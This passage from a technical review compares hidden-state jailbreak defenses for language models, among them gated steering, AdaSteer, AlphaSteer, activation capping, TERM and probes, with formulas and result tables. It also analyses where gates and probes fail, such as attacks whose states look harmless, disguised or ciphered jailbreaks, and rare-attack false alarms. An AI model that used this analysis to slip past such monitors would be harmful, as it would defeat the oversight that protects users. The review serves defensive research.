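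The control still leaves several explanations open: every feature might be entangled with general ability, this autoencoder might have found poor features, or any edit this large at the sixth layer might break the model. Testing a random vector of the same length would have helped to separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

### Better features, less damage

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, argue that earlier work steered too few features and chose them badly. They compare feature values between a harmful request on its own and the same request inside a jailbreak, using only the words that both prompts share, which removes most of the difference in surrounding text. They use a statistical test to keep the features that shift consistently across 2,020 such pairs, then rank these by the size of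 the median shift relative to its spread. The edit moves the top features back towards their values in the plain request. For example, if a feature averages 2 in plain requests and 0.5 inside jailbreaks, the edit adds 1.5, multiplied by a strength setting.

Effective protection usually took tens to hundreds of features. MMLU scores stayed nearly level even when safety improved a lot, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this held for all four models or only three. On Llama 3.1, dropping either the word matching or the statistical test when choosing features worsened the tradeoff between safety and usefulness, and dropping both produced a model that was safe but barely useful. Since the autoencoder and the model stayed the same, the choice of features must account for the difference.

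This result counts heavily against the idea that fixed edits must damage general knowledge, because the method is itself a fixed edit. Once the features and strength are set, it amounts to adding one precomputed vector to every hidden state, which is nearly what clamping does. The two methods use different vectors and edit different layers. Assogba and colleagues edited layers near the middle of each model, while O'Brien and colleagues edited the sixth of 32. Clamping pushes the model towards refusing, whereas this edit tries to undo what the jailbreak did to the request.

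As safety rose, however, scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions, fell roughly in proportion. Many jailbreaks work by giving the model elaborate instructions, so an edit that makes it less responsive to those may also make it less responsive to ordinary ones. That would be a different kind of entanglement, between resisting jailbreaks and doing as the user asks. The paper's overall utility score averages MMLU, IFEval and a fluency rating, so it doesn't directly measure refusals of harmless prompts or errors in multi-step arithmetic, both side effects that O'Brien and colleagues had found. Leaving out arithmetic could matter, because Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found that GSM8K scores fell by ten points on average at steering settings chosen to protect MMLU.

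Some of the damage in 2024 probably came from the autoencoders used, and two other papers support this. *CorrSteer* (2025) selects features by how well their values correlate with success on a task. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it raised the score on HarmBench's harmful requests by 27.1 points, through more refusals, with an MMLU loss of 0.21%. False refusals stayed low, but only on XSTest, an easy test. *AbsTopK* (2025) changes the autoencoder so that it can keep strongly negative feature values as well as positive ones. Conventional autoencoders improved safety but lowered MMLU scores. The new design lowered them less, though its protection was sometimes slightly weaker than that of a plain difference of averages.

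### Pushing states out of their normal range

Another explanation is that the edit pushes hidden states too far. According to *Why Steering Works* (2026), a model's hidden states lie roughly on a curved surface that occupies only a small part of the available space. Later layers learned to process states on or near that surface. Pushing a state far enough in a straight line moves it off the surface, whatever concept the direction represents, and those layers then process it unreliably.

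Adding a vector also changes both the direction and the length of a state. For example, if a state has length 10, a push of 10 at right angles to it turns it by 45° and stretches it to 14.1, while a push of 20 turns it by 63° and stretches it to 22.4. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates these effects. For the concepts it covers, most of the information was in the state's direction rather than its length, but length still affected stability. At high strengths, a modest increase in length improved the text's fluency by a factor of up to 1.8 on a standard measure, with little change in the steering effect. If the harm from the same push depends on the length of the resulting state, at least part of that harm comes from how the edit works rather than from what the direction means.

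This would explain why philosophy did as much damage as refusal. It also fits the arithmetic scores on Llama, which held up to a clamp of 1.5 and had collapsed by 3. It fits the MMLU scores less well, because they fell slightly at every step from the weakest clamp onwards. One would expect a small, steady loss like that if the direction overlapped slightly with things the model needs. Overlap may well account for the early losses, and unreadable states for the collapse.

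### How many directions carry refusal

Several studies suggest that developers can choose among multiple directions that control refusal, rather than having to accept the side effects of a single one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found, in every model it covered, regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Wang and colleagues extracted directions with three statistical methods, and on one of their two models all three gave reliable control over safety refusals.

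The examples used to compute a direction also matter. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions from seven datasets. They scored each direction by the share of prompts it could flip at some strength, towards refusal or compliance, without wrecking the reply. On Llama 3.1, the scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.96. Because directions all meant to represent refusal varied this much, a bad result from any one of them is weak evidence about refusal itself.

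Choosing a different refusal direction may not reduce false refusals. The eleven directions that Joad and colleagues compared all gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. Their analysis with sparse autoencoders suggests this is because different kinds of refusal share a small core of features, while a longer list of specialized features affects the wording. Steering with the ten features most associated with a given kind of refusal produced the same trade-off. On Gemma, steering with the hate speech features made the model refuse 100% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. Random features had much weaker effects. A developer may be able to find a refusal direction that preserves arithmetic ability, but a direction that pushes every prompt towards refusal seems less likely to spare harmless questions.

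Some evidence also supports entanglement. A few of the shared features seemed to represent harm in one dataset and the limits of the model's abilities in another. When Wang and colleagues removed three or more directions from a small Qwen model, its replies became less coherent, which they read as a possible sign of overlap with general abilities. However, removing directions differs from adding one, and removing a single direction was enough to suppress safety refusals without making replies less coherent.

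### Predicting the side effects

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, makes the idea of entanglement measurable. For a small push of strength α along a feature's direction d, the change in some other feature j in a later layer is approximately

change in feature j ≈ α(g · d)

where g is the direction in which feature j is most sensitive to changes in the state. If the two directions are at right angles, feature j doesn't move. A feature is entangled to the extent that its direction overlaps with many such sensitivities, so entanglement comes in degrees.

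Duan steered 300 features in each of four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. He counted how many later features moved noticeably per unit of change in the output, and recorded how consistent the effect was across texts. He then tried to predict both measures from statistics available before any steering, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles those of other features, which features tend to be active alongside it, and how strongly it affects the choice of the next word. The rank correlation between predicted and measured counts was 0.63 on Llama and 0.38 on Gemma 2 2B, the weakest case.

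Features evidently differ in how cleanly they steer, and these differences are partly predictable. This supports a moderate version of the entanglement claim and is evidence against the view that the size of the push alone explains the side effects. The predictions were less useful for choosing features. On Llama, the features with the best predicted scores disturbed about a quarter fewer other features than those with the worst, but their effects were no more consistent. On GPT-2 both measures improved, and on Gemma the gain was tiny. The most informative statistic also changed from model to model, so a developer would have to repeat the analysis for each one. O'Brien and colleagues had hoped that larger autoencoders would yield more precise features. When Duan repeated the Llama experiment with an autoencoder four times as large, side effects remained predictable, but selecting features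 by prediction became less reliable.

None of these experiments looked at refusal features specifically or measured exam scores, so it is unknown how much accuracy such screening would preserve in a safety defense. Even a well-screened feature would act on every prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped feature 22373 only on prompts that a separate classifier had flagged as unsafe, the MMLU score returned to 66.19%.

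## The case that selective edits can avoid the damage

Several research groups argue that editing hidden states does damage mainly because the edit acts on every prompt, so a defense should act selectively. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, added a classifier to control when their clamp applies, without refining the clamp itself. Even a clamp that halves MMLU scores won't affect exam answers if the system never applies it to exam questions. Refusal may well be entangled with other abilities, but if the edit acts only on harmful requests, only the people who send them would notice.

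With a selective method, the difficulty becomes working out from the hidden states which prompts to act on. The method's mistakes determine how many attacks get through and how many harmless answers get worse.

### Steering only when a condition is met

Conditional activation steering, or CAST, is the simplest selective method. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use one vector, v, to push towards refusal and a second, the condition vector c, to decide whether to push:

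h′ = h + f·αv, where f = 1 if sim(h, part of h along c) > θ, and f = 0 otherwise

Here sim is cosine similarity and θ is a threshold. For example, if h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the part of h along c is (3, 0), and its cosine similarity with h is 3/5, or 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would trigger the push and a threshold of 0.7 would not. (In practice the researchers also compress the projected numbers before comparing them.)

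To compute c, they had a model write 4,050 harmful prompts across 45 categories and paired each with an everyday instruction. They averaged the hidden states over each prompt's tokens and took the direction that best separated the two groups. A search over layers and thresholds then found the gate with the highest F1 score, which balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms. The search tried steering when the similarity was above the threshold and when it was below, and on three of the seven models the best gate steered below it. The gate steered below 0.048 at layer 7 on Hermes 2 Pro, a model based on Llama 3, and above 0.558 at layer 2 on Zephyr, so a threshold found for one model can't be reused on another.

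The system checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt. If the condition is met, the system adds v at every token of the answer. Otherwise, the whole answer is unprotected.

Lee and colleagues tested each model on 450 harmful requests and 500 everyday instructions. The table gives refusal rates for four of the seven models.

| Model | Harmful: undefended | Harmful: fixed edit | Harmful: gated | Harmless: undefended | Harmless: fixed edit | Harmless: gated |
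|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.33% | 98.00% | 83.33% | 1.00% | 91.80% | 2.40% |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.78% | 99.11% | 83.33% | 2.40% | 98.60% | 3.00% |
| Zephyr | 35.78% | 99.33% | 88.22% | 0.20% | 94.80% | 6.80% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.67% | 84.44% | 86.67% | 3.00% | 80.60% | 3.20% |

The fixed edit raised false refusals by at least 45 points on every model, but the gate kept the rise below 7 points. On six of the seven models, the gate provided between 7 and 16 points less protection than the fixed edit because it missed some harmful requests.

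This was an easy test for a gate because the harmful and harmless requests were so different. The harmful ones were plainly worded, with no jailbreaks, and the harmless ones were instructions such as naming the continent that Tunisia is in. Lee and colleagues reported refusals but no ability scores. Their refusal detector counted any reply containing words such as "illegal" or "harmful" as a refusal, though some real answers also contain those words.

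They also showed that developers can combine conditions, such as refusing both hate speech and requests for legal opinions, or reverse a condition so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. Restricting a model to one subject worked better when that subject was more distinct from the others. This would be expected if the gate mostly detects topics, and such a gate would have trouble with harmless questions about dangerous topics.

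### Setting the strength for each prompt

CAST gives every flagged prompt the same push, although some jailbreaks take more force to stop than others. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, vary the push with the prompt. They take two readings from the hidden state, both measured from μ, the average state for harmful prompts that the model answered:

refusal reading = (h − μ)·d, where d runs from μ to the average for harmful prompts that the model refused

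harmlessness reading = (h − μ)·g, where g runs from μ to the average for harmless prompts that the model answered

Each reading sets a strength, and the edit uses both:

h′ = h + λ₁d + λ₂u, where λ₁ = w₁ × refusal reading + b₁ and λ₂ = w₂ × harmlessness reading + b₂

The vector u is the part of g that lies along d, so at any one layer both terms move the state along the same line. Together they amount to a single push towards or away from refusal. The new feature is that the size of this push depends on two readings.

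To set λ₁, the researchers took harmful prompts that the model had answered, recorded how hard they had to push each prompt's state before the model refused, and fitted a line to the results. States further from refusal needed a harder push. They set λ₂ the same way, using harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model had wrongly refused. They used a small set of jailbreaks, separate from the test set, to help refine the lines.

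The refusal reading alone would not have worked. On Llama 3.1, the average λ₁ was 0.08 for prompts from GCG, the attack that appends a computed string of characters, 0.08 for the safe prompts in XSTest, and 0.09 for ordinary requests. The harmlessness reading separated them, with an average λ₂ of 0.01 for GCG, 0.32 for XSTest and 0.22 for ordinary requests. When the researchers removed the harmlessness term, the defense still stopped about 92% of attacks on Llama, but the model answered only about 74% of safe prompts, down from about 98%.

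With both terms, AdaSteer raised the share of attacks stopped, averaged over seven kinds of jailbreak, from 38.14% to 91.86% on Llama, from 41.43% to 91.71% on Qwen2.5, and from 30.29% to 85.86% on Gemma 2. The share of harmless prompts from XSTest and OKTest that the models answered rose from 94.40% to 97.85% on Llama and from 86.25% to 92.80% on Gemma, but fell from 95.00% to 91.10% on Qwen.

Zhao and colleagues measured general usefulness with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the defended model's replies with the original model's and 50% means they are equally good. The scores were between 48% and 50%. That is reassuring about ordinary conversation, but AlpacaEval doesn't test multi-step arithmetic, the ability that fixed edits had damaged most.

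### A push that vanishes on harmless states

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, compute the push by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix, Δ:

h′ = h + λΔh

Ideally Δh would be zero for every harmless prompt and equal to the refusal vector r for every harmful one. The researchers collect the states of many harmless prompts and consider only matrices that map all of them to zero. Among those, they choose the matrix that maps the sampled harmful states closest to r, with a penalty on large entries to prevent overfitting.

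A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose the sampled harmless states are (2, 0) and (3, 0), the sampled harmful state is (2, 4), and r = (−2, 4). A matrix that turns (2, 0) into (0, 0) must have zeros in its first column, so its output can depend only on the second number of the state. Without the penalty, the matrix that turns (2, 4) into r has first row (0, −0.5) and second row (0, 1). With λ = 1, this matrix has the following effects on old and new prompts.

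| Prompt | State | Push | Share of the full refusal push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, sampled | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | None |
| Harmless, new | (7, 0) | (0, 0) | None |
| Harmless, new | (2, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | A quarter |
| Harmless, new | (2, 3) | (−1.5, 3) | Three quarters |
| Harmful, sampled | (2, 4) | (−2, 4) | All |
| Harmful, new | (6, 0) | (0, 0) | None |

The guarantee covers the sampled states and any state made by scaling and adding them, such as (7, 0). For those prompts the push is zero however large λ is. The guarantee doesn't cover a harmless prompt whose state has a component in the null space, meaning the directions in which the sample has no component. For example, a question about poisons might have a state like (2, 3) and get most of the refusal push. The last row shows the opposite problem, an attack whose state looks entirely harmless.

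In a real model even the first guarantee is approximate. With enough harmless prompts, the states vary at least slightly in every direction, so only the zero matrix satisfies the condition exactly. Sheng and colleagues therefore take the directions in which harmless states have the smallest components and treat those components as zero. If the sampled states in the example were (2, 0.1) and (3, −0.1), this procedure would give the first state about 3% of the full push, and doubling λ would double both pushes.

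The results are the best evidence that selectivity itself prevents the damage, because the researchers also tested the same refusal vector as a fixed edit.

| Model and defense | Attacks stopped | Safe XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, undefended | 48.00% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1, fixed edit | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1, AlphaSteer | 91.93% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5, undefended | 20.57% | 97.2% | 96% |
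| Qwen2.5, fixed edit | 100% | 71.6% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5, AlphaSteer | 97.29% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma 2, undefended | 24.69% | 82.0% | 79% |
| Gemma 2, fixed edit | 99.37% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2, AlphaSteer | 98.20% | 79.2% | 79% |

Applying a vector to Gemma regardless of the prompt left it unable to solve any of the arithmetic problems. When its use depended on the prompt, the same vector did not lower Gemma's score on those problems. With this prompt-dependent method, the average score over four tests, including AlpacaEval and a set of harder mathematics problems, went from 67.1 to 67.3 for Llama, from 77.6 to 75.9 for Qwen and from 63.8 to 62.4 for Gemma.

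AlphaSteer was weakest against requests written in cipher, stopping 63% of them on Llama. Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026) argue in *Detecting What Queries Seek* that it often does much worse against unfamiliar attacks because its matrix depends on examples of known ones. They didn't include AlphaSteer in their comparison, so this is more a plausible worry than a finding.

### Capping along the Assistant Axis

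Refusal isn't the only direction a defense can use. Some jailbreaks tell the model to play a character who would comply, and Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, a different group from the one behind X-Boundary, try to keep the model from getting too far into character. They had models answer questions as 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and then as themselves. The Assistant Axis, v, is the average state for ordinary answers minus the average state for answers in character. Activation capping stops the state from falling below a set position, τ, on this axis:

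h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

If v has length one, τ is 5 and the state's position h·v is 2, the minimum is −3 and the edit adds 3v, which raises the position to 5. If the position is already 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The size of the edit depends on how far the position is below τ, so the method needs no separate gate.

Lu and colleagues chose τ by testing the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the positions of 912,000 responses, some in character and some out of it. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. It is also roughly the average position of the model's ordinary answers, so many of them must fall a little below it and get a small nudge. Capping one layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, in both cases past the middle of the model.

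Capping reduced harmful responses to 1,100 character-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. It did not lower overall performance on four tests: IFEval, GSM8K, a harder version of MMLU, and EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence. Some settings raised scores slightly. The models were much larger than those in most work on steering, which makes the result more relevant to the systems people use.

The protection is partial, though. Between 65% and 89% of these jailbreaks worked on the undefended models, so a 60% reduction would still let through roughly a quarter to a third of them. The researchers also chose the layers and threshold using results from these same tests, which probably makes the outcome look slightly better than it is. None of the four tests measures false refusals or fiction writing. The lack of a fiction test matters because requests for a particular authorial voice moved models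 away from the Assistant end of the axis, so capping could make a model worse at them.

### Scaling the model's own updates

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely the model spreads its attention while it answers, and weakens or reverses the effect of one layer if the spread stays unusually wide. The method does not use a refusal direction.

Attention is the part of a layer that carries information between tokens. For each token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Normalized entropy measures how evenly they are spread over K tokens:

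H = −(sum of p × log p over all the weights p) / log K

With four tokens, H is 0 if one token gets all the weight and 1 if each gets a quarter. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.68. Each layer computes several sets of weights in parallel, and TERM averages H over all of them and over a stretch of recent tokens.

A high value means little by itself, since some harmless prompts naturally spread attention widely and some coded attacks concentrate it. TERM therefore compares the value at each step t of the answer with the value at the end of the same prompt, and subtracts a small margin, δ:

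D(t) = H(t) − H(prompt) − δ

The typical size of D varies between models and over the course of an answer. To correct for this, TERM keeps a running average of D², called S, and turns the rescaled deviation into a number between 0 and 1:

S(t) = (1 − a)·S(t−1) + a·D(t)²

η(t) = sigmoid(k·(D(t)/√S(t) − τ))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that takes large negative numbers close to 0 and large positive ones close to 1. The constants a, k and τ set how fast the average updates, how steep the curve is, and where it is centred. One odd token shouldn't trigger the defense, so the signal builds up over time:

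C(t) = ρ·C(t−1) + (1 − ρ)·η(t), starting from C = 0

Finally, C sets a multiplier for the layer's update, the amount that the layer adds to the residual stream:

ω(t) = 1 − β·C(t), but never less than −1

layer's output = layer's input + ω(t) × layer's update

A multiplier of 1 leaves the layer alone, 0 removes its contribution and −1 reverses it. TERM applies the multiplier only at the most recent token positions. Suppose ρ = 0.8 and β = 3, and η stays at 0.9 because attention is persistently wide:

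| Token of the answer | C | Multiplier ω |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.44 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.66 | −0.99 |

By the sixth token, the layer's contribution is almost fully reversed. If η stayed at 0.05 instead, C would level off at 0.05 and ω at 0.85. The sigmoid never reaches zero, so TERM changes harmless answers slightly too.

Dang and colleagues tested TERM on the same seven kinds of attack that AdaSteer's paper used, and on XSTest and OKTest.

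| | Undefended | CAST | AdaSteer | TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, attacks stopped | 38.14% | 63.43% | 91.86% | 97.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, false refusals | 5.60% | 5.00% | 2.13% | 1.43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, attacks stopped | 41.43% | 42.00% | 91.71% | 98.43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, false refusals | 5.00% | 4.40% | 8.90% | 0.60% |
| Gemma 2 9B, attacks stopped | 30.29% | 34.14% | 85.86% | 89.29% |
| Gemma 2 9B, false refusals | 13.73% | 18.07% | 7.20% | 6.77% |

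On all three models, TERM stopped more attacks than any other method compared, and it refused fewer harmless prompts than the undefended model did. Its AlpacaEval scores were between 48.8% and 51.9%, so it doesn't seem to have harmed ordinary conversation. However, a refusal rate of 1.43% on XSTest and OKTest is weak evidence of how it would perform on OR-Bench or PHTest.

The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time, again on Llama 3.1 8B.

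| Version | Attacks stopped | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.00% | 1.43% |
| Without the prompt's own baseline | 93.71% | 77.83% |
| Without accumulation over time | 94.00% | 83.40% |
| Without rescaling by typical size | 40.86% | 4.63% |
| Without negative multipliers | 41.71% | 3.30% |

Without the baseline or the accumulation, TERM still stopped nearly all the attacks but made the model refuse about four in five harmless prompts. The edit itself is evidently as unselective as any fixed push, and the full method's low false refusal rate comes from the signal that controls the edit. This result supports the case for selective edits, but it also shows that they depend heavily on that signal.

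Without negative multipliers, the method stopped barely more attacks than no defense, so the protection comes almost entirely from reversing the layer's update. It isn't clear why this reversal produces refusals. Dang and colleagues computed a refusal direction afterwards and found that TERM moved GCG prompts towards it and XSTest prompts away from it, but this doesn't explain why reversing the update causes those shifts.

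The researchers may also have chosen the layer with too easy a test. They picked it by how well attention entropy separated harmful requests from GSM8K problems, and primary-school arithmetic is very unlike a harmful request. With the layer chosen, the other settings mattered little on Llama. Across the values they tried, TERM stopped at least 94.5% of attacks and kept false refusals on XSTest at or below 6%.

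Results on other models were less consistent. On Gemma3-4B, the share of attacks stopped rose from 42.71% to 63.29%, but false refusals rose from 8.67% to 11.74%. On Qwen3-14B, the share of attacks stopped rose only 6.4 points, from 72.71% to 79.14%, while false refusals rose from 2.87% to 7.40%. The share stopped rose by less than 2 points on Qwen3-8B but by 42 points on the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Dang and colleagues report an improvement on every model because their combined score subtracts the false refusal rate from the share of attacks stopped. Qwen3-14B improved by about two points on that score, but a developer whose users are nearly all harmless would probably not accept the added false refusals. The tests also did not include attackers who adapt to the defense.

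### How gates fail

A gate can make two kinds of mistake. If it misses an attack, the model has no more protection than it had before. If it flags a harmless prompt, that prompt bears the full cost of the edit. Suppose an edit cuts accuracy on arithmetic from 80% to 20%, and the gate wrongly flags 5% of arithmetic questions at random. Average accuracy is then

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77%

The loss could be larger in practice because gates tend to misclassify whole kinds of prompt rather than make mistakes at random. If this gate flags every arithmetic question, accuracy is 20%.

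Something like this happened when Sheng and colleagues ran CAST, which scored 0% on GSM8K with all three of their models. They concluded that the gate had classified mathematics as malicious. The same models still answered between 76% and 94% of XSTest's safe prompts, so a developer who didn't test arithmetic would not have known that anything was wrong. Luo and colleagues found a similar failure on Gemma3-4B, where CAST lowered the GSM8K score from 84.7% to 24.7%. The model declined to calculate how many grams of chips a person could eat within a daily calorie target because the request concerned food that could cause harm. Yet CAST left GSM8K almost unchanged on Phi4-mini, another small model. Both groups were promoting rival methods and set CAST up themselves, so a better-chosen threshold might have avoided some of these losses.

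Missed attacks are harder to notice, because a gate that never opens leaves every ability score unchanged. In Luo and colleagues' tests, SCANS, another gated method, did not change Phi4-mini's MMLU or GSM8K scores. But it raised the share of attacks stopped only from 66.4% to 67.6%, and the share of XSTest's safe prompts answered fell from 90.0% to 69.6%. The gate evidently reacted to dangerous-sounding words, which the harmless questions contained and the disguised attacks hid. CAST did almost nothing for Qwen2.5 in AdaSteer's tests, for what Zhao and colleagues describe as a similar reason. They say its condition vector distinguishes plain harmful requests from harmless ones, but jailbreaks imitate harmless ones.

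Stronger steering doesn't help when the gate misses an attack. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used CAST to reduce toxic text and found that with a strict gate, raising the strength hardly helped because the steering seldom switched on. A looser threshold would catch more harmful prompts but also flag more harmless ones.

The usual way of choosing a gate's threshold hides how many harmless requests it will flag. Lee and colleagues tuned CAST by F1 score on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and Canesse and colleagues also used F1 to choose their version of its gate. A gate that catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 0.92 on a balanced set. But if only one message in a thousand is harmful, then out of 100,000 messages the gate catches 90 attacks and flags 4,995 harmless requests, so about 98% of the messages that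 trigger the edit are harmless.

Gating removes the usual reason to keep an edit weak. Luo and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a precise gate lets the developer use a large strength against unknown attacks. The advantage holds only when the gate is right, because the strength of the edit matters a great deal for harmless prompts that the gate flags by mistake.

One way to limit the damage is to make smaller edits in doubtful cases. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for steering models towards honesty and compassion, not refusal. Both methods check each token separately and edit it only if its position on the steering direction, p, falls below a boundary, m. The first method moves every such token to a fixed target. The second reflects it across the boundary, adding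 2(m − p) at normal strength. If the boundary is 0 and the target is 4, the first method moves a token at −0.2 by 4.2, and the second moves it by 0.4.

On Llama 3.3 70B, many neutral tokens from ordinary test questions fell near or below the honesty boundary. The fixed target lowered the model's ability scores, while reflection preserved them best. Uniform steering, which has no gate, lowered scores on all three ability tests. AdaSteer, AlphaSteer and activation capping also vary the strength of the push, so a small error in assessing a prompt should do little damage.

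Developers can also give the gate a better signal. Luo and colleagues argue that the residual stream mixes too much together, including the wording that attackers use as a disguise. Their gate reads the output of a layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately after attention has gathered the context. They average this output over the prompt, reduce it to fewer dimensions, and compare it with the average harmful prompt and the average harmless one:

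steer if cos(prompt, harmful average) − cos(prompt, harmless average) ≥ θ

On Gemma3-4B, this gated defense stopped 97.4% of attacks, up from 44.0%, while GSM8K accuracy fell from 84.7% to 84.3%. Across four tests, including XSTest, the average loss was about 2 points on each of three models. A version whose gate used the residual stream instead was both less safe and less useful.

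## The case for reading hidden states without editing them

A gate already has to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. If it is accurate enough to justify changing the model's hidden states, a developer could use it to stop the answer instead. Probes take this approach. A probe reads the hidden states without changing them, so a harmless request that it doesn't flag gets the same answer that the undefended model would have given. The main drawback for users is false alarms on harmless requests.

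### Training a probe to read an unfinished answer

The simplest probe turns a hidden state h into a score z, and the score into a probability of harm p:

z = w·h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training fits the weights w and the offset b to examples labelled harmful or harmless. The usual loss is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. A score of 2, for instance, gives p = 0.88, so the loss is 0.13 if the example is harmful and 2.13 if it is harmless.

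Some probes take only one reading per prompt. *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) reads the last token of the prompt at one layer, so any refusal comes before the model writes anything. This never cuts an answer off halfway, but it can't catch harm that becomes apparent only in the answer. In the paper's plots, jailbreaks lay further from ordinary prompts than plain malicious requests did, so a probe like this may partly be detecting the unusual form of jailbreaks rather than harm.

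Other probes keep reading as the model writes. This makes training harder, because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge an unfinished one. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, consider two conversations that begin with the same harmless passage, only one of which turns harmful. The usual loss, applied at every token, pushes the probability for the shared passage towards 0.5, although nothing harmful has happened yet. They therefore weight the loss at each token t:

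weight at t = e^(s(t)/τ) / (sum of e^(s/τ) over all tokens)

Here s is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. If a harmful exchange has scores of −3, −1 and 4 at three points, the last point gets 99% of the weight, so training barely penalizes the probe for rating the opening harmless. If the exchange is harmless, nearly all the weight falls on the mistaken 4. This weighting suits a system that stops the answer after a single alarm.

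The averaging is there because a long answer gives a probe many chances to be wrong. If every token had an independent 0.01% chance of a stray high score, a probe that acted on single tokens would stop about 10% of harmless answers that were 1,000 tokens long. When the probe is in use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the 16-token average with a running one, which needs only one stored number:

S(t) = (1 − a)·S(t−1) + a·z(t)

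Suppose a is 0.1, the system stops the answer when S passes 3, and S is currently −2. One stray token with a score of 8 raises S only to −1. If every token from then on scores 8, S passes 3 at the seventh token, so smoothing lets a few harmful words through before the system stops the answer.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to break Anthropic's models, the probe trained with both weighting and averaging let the fewest attacks through, and the one trained with neither let through the most. Attack success was about 1.4% when the probe read every layer of the model and higher when it read fewer.

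### Choosing a threshold

A developer can aim for a particular refusal rate by running the probe on a large sample of ordinary conversations, recording the highest smoothed score in each, and setting the threshold from those scores. With 10,000 conversations and a target of 0.1%, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, which makes those classifiers' attack success rates comparable.

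As with gates, even a rate that low produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the probe detects 90% of harmful requests. In a million requests, it would stop 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 11 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests stopped, per million | Harmless requests stopped for each harmful one |
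|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 11 |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 44 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 111 |

Whether a ratio of 11 to 1 is acceptable depends on the harm. It seems more reasonable for stopping help with a nerve agent than for stopping rude jokes. The average also hides how unevenly false alarms are distributed. If they were random, a person who sent 20 requests a day would get about seven a year at a rate of 0.1%, but in practice they mostly affect people who work near the forbidden subject.

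### An early comparison with rerouting

In 2024, Zou and colleagues compared probes with their rerouting method. They trained the probes on the same harmful and harmless text they had used for rerouting. Each probe read one layer of its model (the 16th in Mistral and the last in Llama 3). If any token of the answer scored above a threshold, the system stopped and showed a refusal message. They set the threshold so that the system refused WildChat requests about as often as the rerouted model did.

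The better of their two probes was a small neural network with two hidden layers. The averages below cover plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack, a smaller set than the one used for the main rerouting results.

| | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, probe | Mistral, rerouted | Llama 3, undefended | Llama 3, probe | Llama 3, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat requests refused | 2.0% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
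| Success of plain harmful requests | 57.8% | 12.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Success of hand-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 80.6% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 32.6% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

Rerouting protected both models better on average, though on Mistral the probe did slightly better against hand-written jailbreaks. A purely linear probe was weaker, averaging 19.0% on Mistral and 9.0% on Llama 3.

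The comparison is unfair to both methods. It favors the probes because, as Zou and colleagues point out, the attackers didn't know about them and didn't try to evade them. But it also understates what probes can do, because these read only one layer and acted on single tokens, and Cunningham and colleagues later found that more layers and smoothing both helped. Matching the refusal rates also leaves out an advantage of probes. A harmless user stopped by a probe gets a clear message, while one who triggers rerouting may get gibberish.

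### From separate classifiers to probes

Anthropic first tried stopping answers with two additional language models that did not read the main model's hidden states. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one to check the prompt and the other to check the answer as it appeared. They wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it.

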